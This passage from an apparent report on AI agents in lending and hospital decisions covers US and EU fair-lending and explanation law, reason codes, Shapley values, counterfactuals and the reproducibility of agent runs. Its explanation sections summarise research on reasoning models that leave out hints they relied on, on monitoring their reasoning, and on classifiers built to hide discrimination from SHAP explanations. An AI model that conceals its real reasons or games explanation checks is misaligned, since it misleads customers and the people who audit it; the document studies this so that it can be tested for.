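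### What US credit law now requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. For almost 50 years, its regulations also covered disparate impact, which meant that a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender's defence was that the practice met a legitimate business need that no less harmful method could reasonably meet equally well.

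The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, removed this test with effect from 21 July. The regulations now state that the act does not cover disparate impact. Lenders still may not design or apply neutral criteria as proxies for protected characteristics with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging a group.

The CFPB argues that the act's text bans discrimination but, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not refer to the effects of a lender's actions. It also worries that the old test encouraged lenders to balance outcomes by race. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Opponents argued that Congress intended the act to cover effects and that the test matters especially for AI, because intent is hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that the old test could burden AI developers and discourage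 models that expand access to credit.

Federal enforcement had already changed. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB told Congress in spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intent. In August, Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported that the FTC had stopped enforcing such claims too.

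The change is not settled. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* describes a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance that asks a court to cancel the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the plaintiffs' lawyers. Courts could also reject the CFPB's interpretation of the law in an ordinary discrimination case.

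Disparate impact still matters under other laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other credit tied to homes, but Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026) predicts that the change will matter most outside housing, including in credit cards, where the credit-limit agent works. State law may fill some of the gap. NCLC says California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong laws, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. A card issuer with customers in several states therefore still has good reason to measure outcomes by group.

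The federal focus on intent fits agents poorly. An agent may choose pawnshop spending as a variable because it predicts default, without anyone at the bank knowing that it also tracks race. A customer would then struggle to show that anyone designed it as a proxy. The customer might have a stronger case if the bank later tested the score, discovered the connection and kept using the variable. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise the bank not to test the score. That would be bad for customers, and state law is probably the main reason to reject the advice.

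### The health rule on decision tools

Healthcare has a more specific rule in the regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal funding. The rule as it stood in February 2026, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, bars hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support patient care decisions. They must also make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination.

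Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that the rule covers paper flowcharts as well as software. It therefore does not depend on whether the FDA considers a tool a medical device. The rule probably covers the follow-up agent, because the agent's list affects which patients get care. If the agent uses age to predict readmission, as it very likely would, the hospital must identify that use and try to reduce the risk of discrimination.

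The duty to search covers only inputs that "measure" a protected characteristic, so it would probably not apply to the cost-based algorithm in Obermeyer's study, because cost does not measure race. The general ban would still apply, but a hospital that only looked for race, sex and age among the inputs could miss the algorithm's bias. A hospital using an agent would also have to repeat the search whenever the agent changed its variables.

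Hospitals have had to comply since 1 May 2025. Around that time, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* noted that future enforcement was unclear because policy priorities had changed, online guidance was missing and the health department had been reorganised.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Under the old credit rule, a lender could lose a case if a less harmful method would have served its purpose just as well. This encouraged lenders to look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that predicts about as well but has smaller gaps between groups. Such a model often exists, because different variables and settings can give similar accuracy while selecting different people.

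An agent could automate much of the search. It might fit 300 versions of the default score with different targets, variables and treatments of missing income. It would discard any whose accuracy fell more than an agreed amount below the best, then choose the remaining version with the smallest gap in false-positive rates between groups. Suppose the most accurate version has an AUC of 0.810 and wrongly cuts the limits of 2% of reliable payers in one group and 5% in another. If a second version had an AUC of 0.805 and rates of 2.5% and 3.5%, the bank could use it to reduce the gap from three percentage points to one with very little loss of accuracy.

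The expert programs in the skin-lesion experiment used a similar idea to choose among saved versions of a model. Their results suggest that a bank should tell an agent exactly how to search, including which measure to use and how much accuracy it may give up, instead of asking it to be fair.

A large search can also mislead. Among 300 versions, one may show a small gap by luck, so the bank should check the selected version on customers whose data the agent did not use in the search. A bank could also deliberately search for the measure or model that makes its preferred policy look fair, much as the agents in Miao and colleagues' experiment tended to report models that suited their prior beliefs. It should therefore fix the measure in advance and keep the results for every version.

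Federal and state law now put conflicting pressures on lenders. Several lenders asked the CFPB to confirm in its rule that they could still evaluate the demographic effects of their policies, and it declined. Choosing one neutral model for everyone is different from setting separate thresholds by race, but the CFPB's objection to balancing outcomes could make a lender wary of choosing such a model. A lender that never looks for alternative models, however, may struggle to defend itself under state law.

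### Missing group data and small samples

A bank cannot compare groups if it does not know who belongs to them. US lenders generally may not ask credit-card applicants about their race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses, a method they call proxy analysis. Errors in these estimates usually make differences between groups look smaller, but can make them look larger if the errors are related to income or neighbourhood. A bank can reduce this uncertainty by testing whether its conclusions hold under different ways of estimating race. Lenders asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to state that they may use proxy analysis to check their compliance, but it declined.

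Hospitals are more likely to record race and preferred language, but the records may be incomplete. If staff leave these fields blank more often for patients who arrive unconscious or speak little English, an analysis of only the complete records will miss some of the patients most at risk. The hospital should report patients with missing data as a separate group instead of letting the agent drop them.

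Even complete data may include too few people to detect a difference between groups. If an agent's true error rates are 10% in one group and 15% in another, a tester needs about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Richter and colleagues had 656 test images in total. If the rates were 10% and 12%, the tester would need about 3,800 people per group.

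Those figures count only people for whom the error is possible. To compare miss rates, the bank needs 680 defaulters in each group. If 5% of customers default, that means 13,600 customers per group. A large card issuer could have enough customers in broad groups, but perhaps not among older Hispanic women in one state. A single hospital would reach this limit sooner, and it would also affect the subgroup tests that the FDA has proposed for medical devices.

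Combining several months of results gives a larger sample, but only if the agent used the same method throughout. If it wrote new code each month, the combined figure covers several methods and may hide an unfair one. The hospital could keep the code fixed for the test period or run each new version on the same past patients. Either way, it should report the margin of error beside the gap. With 100 patients in a group, a finding of "no significant difference" may only mean that the sample was too small to detect one.

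## What counts as an explanation of an agent's result?

A US lender must tell a customer the principal reasons for refusing or reducing credit, while an EU lender that relies on automated scoring must explain how it used the customer's data. An agent's account of its reasoning is weak evidence for either purpose, because language models often leave out things that influenced them. Calculating the reasons from a fixed model that people can read is safer.

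### Who needs an explanation, and of what

An explanation can cover a single decision, a model or the course of an agent's run. The right choice depends on what the reader needs the explanation for.

| Reader | What they need to do | What the explanation should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cardholder or patient | Correct an error, contest the result or change something | One decision |
| Loan officer or nurse | Decide whether to follow a recommendation | One decision, and where the model tends to fail |
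| Validator | Judge whether the method is sound | The model, and the agent's choices during the run |
| Regulator | Check whether the bank or hospital followed the rules | All three |

An explanation of how a model works overall may not apply to a particular person. Heavy use of a card's limit may be the strongest predictor of default across 100,000 accounts and still have nothing to do with a customer who rarely uses the card. Explaining the model or one person's score also leaves out the choices the agent made during its run. If the agent chose to predict missed payments instead of dollars lost, that choice may have affected the customer more than any variable in the score.

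### Reasons in a US adverse action notice

A US lender that refuses a completed application must generally send an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving it. If the lender worsens the terms of an existing account, it generally has 30 days from that change to send the notice. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, the notice must either state the reasons or tell the customer how to request them within 60 days. The lender must give the specific, principal reasons and cannot simply cite its internal policies or a failing score.

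The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this rule, requires each reason to accurately describe a factor the lender considered or scored. The lender may not omit a principal reason, even one that would puzzle the customer, such as the age of their car. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The rule sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

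The bank using the credit-limit agent can therefore send a short notice, as long as it is accurate. If an officer only approves the agent's list, the reasons in the notice must come from the score. If the score is inconclusive and the officer then assesses the account and cuts the limit, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment.

An agent may treat missing data, such as a blank income field, as a sign of risk. If the rest of the application is sufficient for a decision, the lender is not allowed to give missing information as its reason for refusal, yet it must disclose the factors it scored. A lender whose model penalises blank fields seems unable to meet both requirements, so it should probably stop its agent from scoring applications this way.

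The CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on how these rules apply to AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) had stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when a complex algorithm makes them hard to identify. A year later, the CFPB (2023) warned lenders against relying on its sample forms when none of the listed reasons fitted. If a lender cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might need to name the type of business.

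The CFPB withdrew both circulars and a 2022 opinion on unfavourable changes to existing accounts, effective 12 May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it would not enforce or rely on the guidance during its review. The regulation and its commentary remain in force, and the main changes that Venable lists in the April 2026 rule do not concern adverse action notices. Lenders must therefore still give accurate reasons, but it is less clear whether "purchasing history" is specific enough.

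Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has criticised the OCC's examiner framework for not addressing AI that rejects creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already gives most consumers a right to reasons for adverse decisions. The audits would add more than the guarantee, because a customer is unlikely to detect a false but plausible reason.

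Colorado will go further than federal law from 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or new account, and let them correct errors. A refused applicant could then see, for example, that the bank had used an old salary. A federal notice that mentions only "income" would not reveal this. The duty to show data may not apply when a bank cuts an existing credit limit.

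### The EU rulings on automated scoring

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has explained in two rulings what this means for credit scores.

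In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The CJEU (2023) ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It had also warned that under SCHUFA's interpretation, the agency would not have to explain the score and the lender would lack the information to do so.

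The ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another, but its reasoning probably also covers a bank's own agent. If an officer approved 20,000 names in an afternoon, the bank would struggle to argue that a person made those decisions. It is less clear whether the reasoning covers a hospital's list, because a court would have to find that missing a follow-up call significantly affects a patient.

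In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The CJEU held that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, which makes faithfulness to the actual process part of the legal test.

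The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. A court-appointed expert in Austria wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave each of the woman's characteristics, and a list of scores from the surrounding months. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because a person could not readily understand either. But a company cannot refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that the calculation is complicated. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

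A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from disclosure altogether. A bank cannot hand over this information if its vendor will not reveal how the agent scores people.

### How a lender derives a reason code

A reason code is a standard phrase, such as "proportion of balances to credit limits", that a lender prints in an adverse action notice. The CFPB's commentary accepts two ways of choosing reason codes from a credit score. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average among applicants who only just passed, or below the average among all applicants.

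Suppose a lender's pass mark is 155 points and an applicant scores 115:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 35 | 70 | 35 | 80 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 42 | 50 | 8 | 90 | 48 |
| Recent credit applications | 38 | 40 | 2 | 42 | 4 |

The applicant's main problem is heavy card use when compared with people who narrowly passed, but a short credit history when compared with everyone. Both answers meet the rule, but the first is more useful because the applicant can pay down a card and can't speed up a credit history. The nearest equivalent for the credit-limit agent would be to compare each customer with those who narrowly avoided a cut.

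This method works only when each factor has its own number of points. In many machine-learning models, factors have no fixed point values because the effect of one factor depends on the others.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a prediction among its inputs even when the inputs interact. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share out the winnings of players who cooperate. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the version that SHAP, a widely used explanation method, applies to models. For feature j among n features:

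φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction for people who share this person's values for the features in S. The formula gives the average change in the prediction when j is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

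With two features, there are only two orders. Suppose the average predicted default risk is 5%. It is 9% for customers who use as much of their limit as this customer does, 7% for those with the same income, and 13% for those who match on both. The values, in percentage points, are:

card use = ½ × (9 − 5) + ½ × (13 − 7) = 5

income = ½ × (7 − 5) + ½ × (13 − 9) = 3

They add up to 8 percentage points, the gap between this customer's 13% and the average of 5%. The bank would name card use as the main reason.

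Now suppose the agent adds a near-copy of the card-use variable, such as last month's balance divided by the limit. The copy adds no information, so every prediction stays the same, but the two variables now share the credit. Each gets about 2.3 points, while income rises to 3.3 and becomes the main reason. A letter that gave only one reason would change from "card use" to "income" although neither the customer nor the risk had changed. A letter with several reasons might mention card use twice and omit something else. The bank can avoid this by grouping closely related variables before it calculates the values.

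Correlation can also produce a reason that the model never used. If a score is based only on pawnshop spending, and people with low incomes use pawnshops more, income helps to predict the score, so the formula gives it a positive value. If the bank printed "income" in the letter, it would breach the requirement to disclose only factors it scored.

Another version of the method fills in the unknown features at random from the whole population, ignoring correlations. A variable the model doesn't use then always gets zero. For a simple scorecard that adds up points, this version exactly reproduces the CFPB's comparison with all applicants, so it is probably the better choice for a US notice. But it tests the model on unrealistic people, such as someone with no credit cards and a large card balance. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest lender could exploit this. They built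 classifiers that discriminated on real records but not on the artificial ones that SHAP generates, so the discrimination was largely hidden from the explanation.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a person's result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this form in 2017, partly because a company can give one without revealing its model. To produce one, a program searches for the smallest change to the person's data that would move the prediction across the decision threshold.

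The customer with a 13% risk owes $4,600 on a card with a $5,000 limit. The bank cuts a customer's limit when the predicted risk is above 8%. If each 10-point fall in the share of the limit in use lowers the predicted risk by one percentage point, that share must fall from 92% to 42% to bring the risk down to 8%. The explanation would be "we would have kept your limit if your balance had been $2,100".

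The customer can understand that sentence and check it. But a higher income might also have kept the risk below 8%, and so might a smaller balance combined with a slightly higher income. The program's definition of "smallest" determines which answer the customer sees. A poorly designed program may also suggest something impossible, such as being older, or change one variable without changing others that depend on it.

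Customers may also read the sentence as a promise. If a customer pays off $2,500 and the agent fits a new model the next month, the bank may still cut the limit. The bank should either keep the model fixed for a stated period or make clear that the explanation applies only to the past decision.

### Can an agent explain itself?

All of these methods assume a fixed model that the bank can run again. When an agent writes and fits a regression, the bank has such a model and can calculate reasons from it without asking the agent. The agent's own account matters when its language model grades each customer's file directly, and when a validator wants to know why the agent made a choice such as dropping blank incomes.

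Language models often write out reasoning before they answer. This text can omit something that influenced the answer, even though it may read like a record of how the model reached it. Researchers test for such omissions by asking a question with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting that one answer is correct. If the model switches to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful account should mention it.

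A bank could run the same test on an agent that grades files by adding a line to each of 1,000 files stating that an earlier analyst had recommended a cut. Suppose 120 grades change from "keep" to "cut". If 20 also change when the bank repeats the run without the line, the line caused roughly 100 of the changes. If only about 30 explanations mention the recommendation, the agent discloses this influence about 30% of the time.

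In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models acknowledge using six kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Training the model to get answers right improved disclosure at first, but the gains soon levelled off. Unfaithful explanations, which left out the hint, also tended to be longer than faithful ones.

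These figures may overstate the problem for long analyses, because the hints were easy to use without written reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning. In December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that outside monitors could follow most leading models' reasoning fairly well, though not perfectly, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

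Current models are several generations newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its 25% is not an estimate for a new agent. The distinction between easy and hard steps still matters for analytic agents. An agent that fits a complicated model will almost always leave working that a validator can read. But it can drop a group of customers in one line of code without stating its real reason, and that exclusion may determine who loses credit. The validator can confirm from the code that the agent dropped them, but has only the agent's own account of why.

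A bank can also test an agent's stated reason directly. If the agent says it cut a customer's limit because of a high balance, the bank can lower the balance in a copy of the file and run the agent several times. If the agent usually still cuts the limit, the stated reason may be false, or another factor may have been enough to produce the same result. The bank should therefore change the other stated factors too, both separately and together. These tests can't rule out the influence of factors the bank didn't test.

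The CFPB's commentary also does not cover an agent that uses a language model to grade files itself. Under the commentary, a lender that does not use a credit-scoring system must give reasons that relate to factors actually reviewed by the *person* making the decision. The safest reading is that an agent's reasons must still be accurate, and that a plausible paragraph from the model does not meet this requirement without testing.

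### Should high-stakes decisions use only simple models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining complex models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. If a simple explanation matched a complex model in every case, nobody would need the complex model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some people. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and those people cannot tell that the explanation they received is wrong.

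Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models are less accurate. For tables of meaningful variables, such as income and payment history, she argues that the difference is often negligible. One of her examples is a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS. In a 2018 competition on home-equity credit, her team built a readable model nearly as accurate as the best complex ones.

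Critics reply that this works less well for images and free text, where individual pixels or words have little meaning. People can also use a readable model and still judge poorly. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which about 3,800 people used models to estimate apartment prices. People who could see a small, transparent model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its serious mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

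Agents strengthen Rudin's case for using readable models in credit scoring. These models used to take more expert time to build, but an agent can now try hundreds with little expert time. A bank could tell its agent to fit the best scorecard with no more than ten variables and the best unrestricted model, then compare them on new customers. If the scorecard predicts almost as well, the bank would need a good reason to choose the model it cannot read.

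Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot justify individual clinical decisions. They gave the example of a heat map that highlights part of a chest X-ray when a model detects pneumonia. The map shows which area was relevant to the model's result, but not whether the model used fluid in the lung or the outline of the heart. A doctor may assume the model used the same feature they would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended thorough testing on different groups of patients instead, and considered explanations more useful for studying a model's overall behaviour.

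Testing has limits too. A model that is right for 95% of patients can be wrong about the one in front of a doctor, and a good explanation could help the doctor notice. In a 2015 study by Rich Caruana and colleagues, a readable model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. More of these patients had survived because hospitals treated them more intensively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent them home. Because the model was readable, the researchers could see this pattern and remove it, even though it would have raised the model's score in an accuracy test on the same hospitals' records.

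The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because Ghassemi and colleagues mainly criticised explanations added to complex models, which Rudin also distrusts. The hospital's follow-up agent uses a table of patient facts, so it can probably use a readable model and test it thoroughly. Doing so would also help the hospital stay within the decision-support exemption. Readable models are harder to build for X-rays, so testing matters more there.

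### Do explanations serve all groups equally?

A lender can approve two groups at equal rates and still explain its decisions to one of them less well. Popoola and Sheppard survey more than 300 publications on this problem. In their illustration, two applicants differ only in their protected group and both receive credit, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. Popoola and Sheppard define explanations as fair if, among people with the same relevant characteristics, the distribution of explanations does not depend on the group.

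Like name-swap tests, this rule is mainly useful for checking a language model that reads whole files, because a scoring model that never receives race or a proxy for it gives two otherwise identical applicants the same Shapley values.

Explanations can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues found this in 2022 when they tested how closely simple explanations matched the underlying model, using data from areas that included finance and healthcare. A bank can measure this gap by checking, for each group, how often changing the factor named in a letter changes the decision.

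Equally accurate explanations may not be equally useful. Following the advice to "pay off $2,500" might take one customer two weeks' income and another two months'. A customer who reads little English may not understand the bank's letter. Popoola and Sheppard call the equal ability to understand and act on explanations "epistemic fairness" and write that no existing metric measures it. A bank could start by showing sample letters to customers from different groups and asking what they would do next.

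They also argue that explanations added after the fact can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because outputs and explanations alone don't show what caused a decision. This is a strong objection to audits in which outsiders see only explanations. A bank that holds the model, its code and its training data can test much more, but it must still make assumptions about which variables are legitimate and which are proxies for group membership.

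### Which explanation meets which legal test?

No court or regulator has ruled on each of these methods, so the table gives the most likely answers.

| Explanation | US adverse action notice | EU explanation of an automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons from a readable scorecard | Yes, if the letter names the largest shortfalls | Yes, if the lender also explains in plain language how it used the data |
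| Shapley values from a complex model | Probably, if the letter names only scored factors and the bank has grouped related variables | Not as a list of numbers, but they can support a plain-language account |
| Counterfactual | Not alone, because it may omit a principal reason | Possibly enough for a credit score |
| Full formula or program | No | No |
| Trace of the run | No | No |
| Language model's own stated reasons | Only if tests show that those factors drove the decision | Only if tests show that they describe what the agent actually did |

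A lender that operates in both places could combine two of these explanations in one letter, giving the principal reasons from a readable scorecard and then a counterfactual for the factor the customer can most easily change. The letter might also satisfy much of the AI Act's right to an explanation if it describes the agent's role in the decision.

Formulas and traces don't explain a result to customers, but validators and regulators need them to check whether the letter is true. The hardest case is an agent whose language model grades people directly, because neither the customer nor the validator has a fixed score to check. A bank could instead use the language model only to extract facts from each file, and use a scorecard to turn those facts into a decision. The letter's reasons would then come from the scorecard, and a customer could dispute any fact the language model misread.

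## Can an agent's analysis be reproduced?

A bank can usually reproduce an agent's past numbers if it kept the code, data, fitted model and software. Getting a new run to reach the same conclusion is much harder. In experiments published in 2026, agents given the same data and question made different choices early in the work and sometimes reported opposite results. Setting the language model to its least random mode does not prevent this.

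### Four levels of reproducibility

People call a result reproducible when very different things match, so a requirement has to specify the level it means.

| Level | What has to match | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every word and line of code the agent writes | Finding out what a software or model update changed |
| Identical numbers | The output of the saved code on the saved data | Answering a customer, examiner or court about a past decision |
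| Same conclusion from a fresh run | The finding or list, within a tolerance, when the same agent starts again | Relying on an agent that repeats its analysis every month |
| Same conclusion from another analyst | The finding, when a different agent or person does the work | Changing a credit policy or a treatment protocol |

In a dispute about one customer's score, the bank usually only needs to get the same numbers again. It has to show how the score was calculated from that day's balances, even if the agent would write a different program today.

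An agent that writes new code every month has to do more to make its analysis reproducible. Suppose two runs on the same data each list 5,000 accounts for a credit cut, and 4,500 accounts, or 90%, appear on both lists. Another 1,000 customers would still keep or lose credit depending on which run the bank used.

Few rules require an agent to produce identical text when it repeats an analysis. The EU's draft Annex 22 comes close to requiring this, but only for critical uses in making medicines. Under the UK's SS1/23, rerunning saved code is not enough, because an independent expert would work from the documentation.

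### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens get picked. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should in theory always produce the same text.

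Running an agent again on the same input often doesn't reproduce its analysis, because computers round numbers. A language model does a vast number of additions for every token, and the computer rounds after each one, so the grouping of the numbers affects the answer. In double precision, a standard number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a list of eight numbers with 102 possible sums, depending on the order of addition.

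Thinking Machines Lab shows that differences between runs do not come mainly from the many processors on a graphics chip finishing in a different order each time, which is a common explanation. When it repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the result was exactly the same every time.

The same prompt can get different answers mainly because of batching. A provider processes requests from many customers together to save time, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. The chip splits up its sums differently for large and small batches, which changes the order of addition. A bank's prompt can therefore get a different answer depending on how many other customers are using the service.

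These differences are tiny and usually change nothing, but they can change which word the agent ranks as most likely when two are almost equally likely, such as "median" and "mean" in a line of code that fills in blank incomes. Everything the agent writes afterwards builds on that word, and the results of one query influence the next. Chains of agents can make this worse. Han ran a small language model on 32 constructed financial cases without fixing the temperature. On average, 91% of a single agent's decisions matched its most common decision for the case, compared with 79% for a chain of ten agents.

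An agent's results can also vary for reasons outside the model's arithmetic. A provider can change the model or its software without changing the name that customers use. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a fault in Anthropic's sampling software that affected only certain batch sizes and caused random anomalies in Claude's output. Balances also change every day, staff correct old records, and a search tool may return different documents after an update.

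An underspecified task can be analysed in more than one way, even when the data are fixed. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six language models 12 years of public-appointment records from the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to write programs that identified reappointments, calculated a rate for each department and year, and fitted a regression. The researchers ran each of 48 combinations of model, prompting style and temperature ten times. Repeated runs of the same combination sometimes gave different results, even at temperature zero.

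Most of the divergence began in data preparation. Some programs ordered tied records differently, which changed the appointment counted as a person's first. Others differed in whether they kept rows with no organisation name. The final estimates fell into distinct clusters, as would be expected if each cluster came from a different combination of these choices. Nearly all runs, like a human analyst's work, found no significant relationship, but a few could have led a reader to conclude that there was one.

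The credit-limit agent would face the same problem if a customer had two income records with the same date. One program might treat the higher figure as the latest and another the lower, and neither would report an error. Cui and Alexander tested only one task, and their models wrote code without seeing its results. An agent that inspects its work might correct some mistakes, but it also has more choices to make.

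### Batch-invariant inference

Thinking Machines Lab dealt with batching by rewriting kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's calculations. Its batch-invariant kernels add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. Only operations that sum many numbers, such as matrix multiplication, need the change. The new kernels are slower because the chip can no longer rearrange a sum to keep all its processors busy.

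The company sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum that is also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The summary also reports a speed test in which a task took 42 seconds with the new kernels, up from 26. A hospital could easily accept waiting about 60% longer for a nightly list, but a bank might not for instant card approvals. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving language models, adopted the method within weeks.

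The kernels can make one model produce identical text across runs on one system. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different chip or software version may still give a different value. A bank that rents a model over the internet cannot install the kernels itself, so it depends on the provider to offer them. The kernels also don't prevent differences caused by changed data, and a small change in the wording of the question can still lead the agent to take different steps.

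### Drift and replay in financial tasks

Khatchadourian and Franco of IBM measured how often models produced the same output when run again on three financial tasks: answering questions about company filings, writing summaries for clients and turning questions into SQL. They ran five models 16 times in each condition, for 480 runs in all, and counted two outputs as identical only if every character matched.

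At temperature zero, two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave the same output every time. GPT-OSS-120B, with 120 billion, was consistent only 12.5% of the time on each task. At a slightly higher temperature, four of the five models still wrote identical SQL every time, while consistency on the filings ranged from 12.5% to 87.5%, so a bank can probably expect more repeatable work from an agent that writes short queries than from one that reads long documents.

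Khatchadourian and Franco tested too few models to support their conclusion that small models suit regulated finance and very large ones do not. With only five, they could not separate the effect of size from differences in design and serving software. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a model with 235 billion parameters gave identical answers once the company had replaced the kernels. A small model's perfect score for reproducibility also doesn't help a bank if the model is worse at the analysis.

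Agents' runs can be compared by the steps they took as well as the decisions they reached. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 runs on invented cases. Some agents decided what to do about suspicious transactions, and others handled errors in financial data. On the data errors, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in every run for 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in every run for only 26%.

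Some of that variation is harmless, because two independent lookups can happen in either order, but some of it is not. In one case, the agent decided in all three runs to quarantine a record with a negative trade price, but in only one run did it call the tool that refers a problem to a person. A bank that compared only the decisions would have missed the difference.

Newer models show a similar gap. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026, running each model three times on each of 100 such cases. The table gives the average share of runs that matched the most common result for their case, excluding cases with faulty records.

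| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names and order of tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs. However, in one run it searched past repairs with a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while in the other two it found an entry describing 50 similar errors. It reached the same decision each time.

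The newer models' 94% and 95% aren't directly comparable with the older model's 84% because the measures differ. When one run in three gives a different answer, the case scores 67% on the newer measure and zero on the older one. If every split was two against one, about 15% of cases for GPT-5.6 Terra and 17% for Claude Sonnet 5 had a differing run, which would put both models close to the older result. The cases also have no independently checked answers, so none of these figures measures how often the agents were right.

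Measured agreement between runs also depends on what the logging system records. Khatchadourian took 48 runs that matched perfectly and deleted the same tool calls from every record. The records still matched perfectly, even with every call deleted. A logging system that misses tool calls can therefore make an agent look consistent.

### Success in every run

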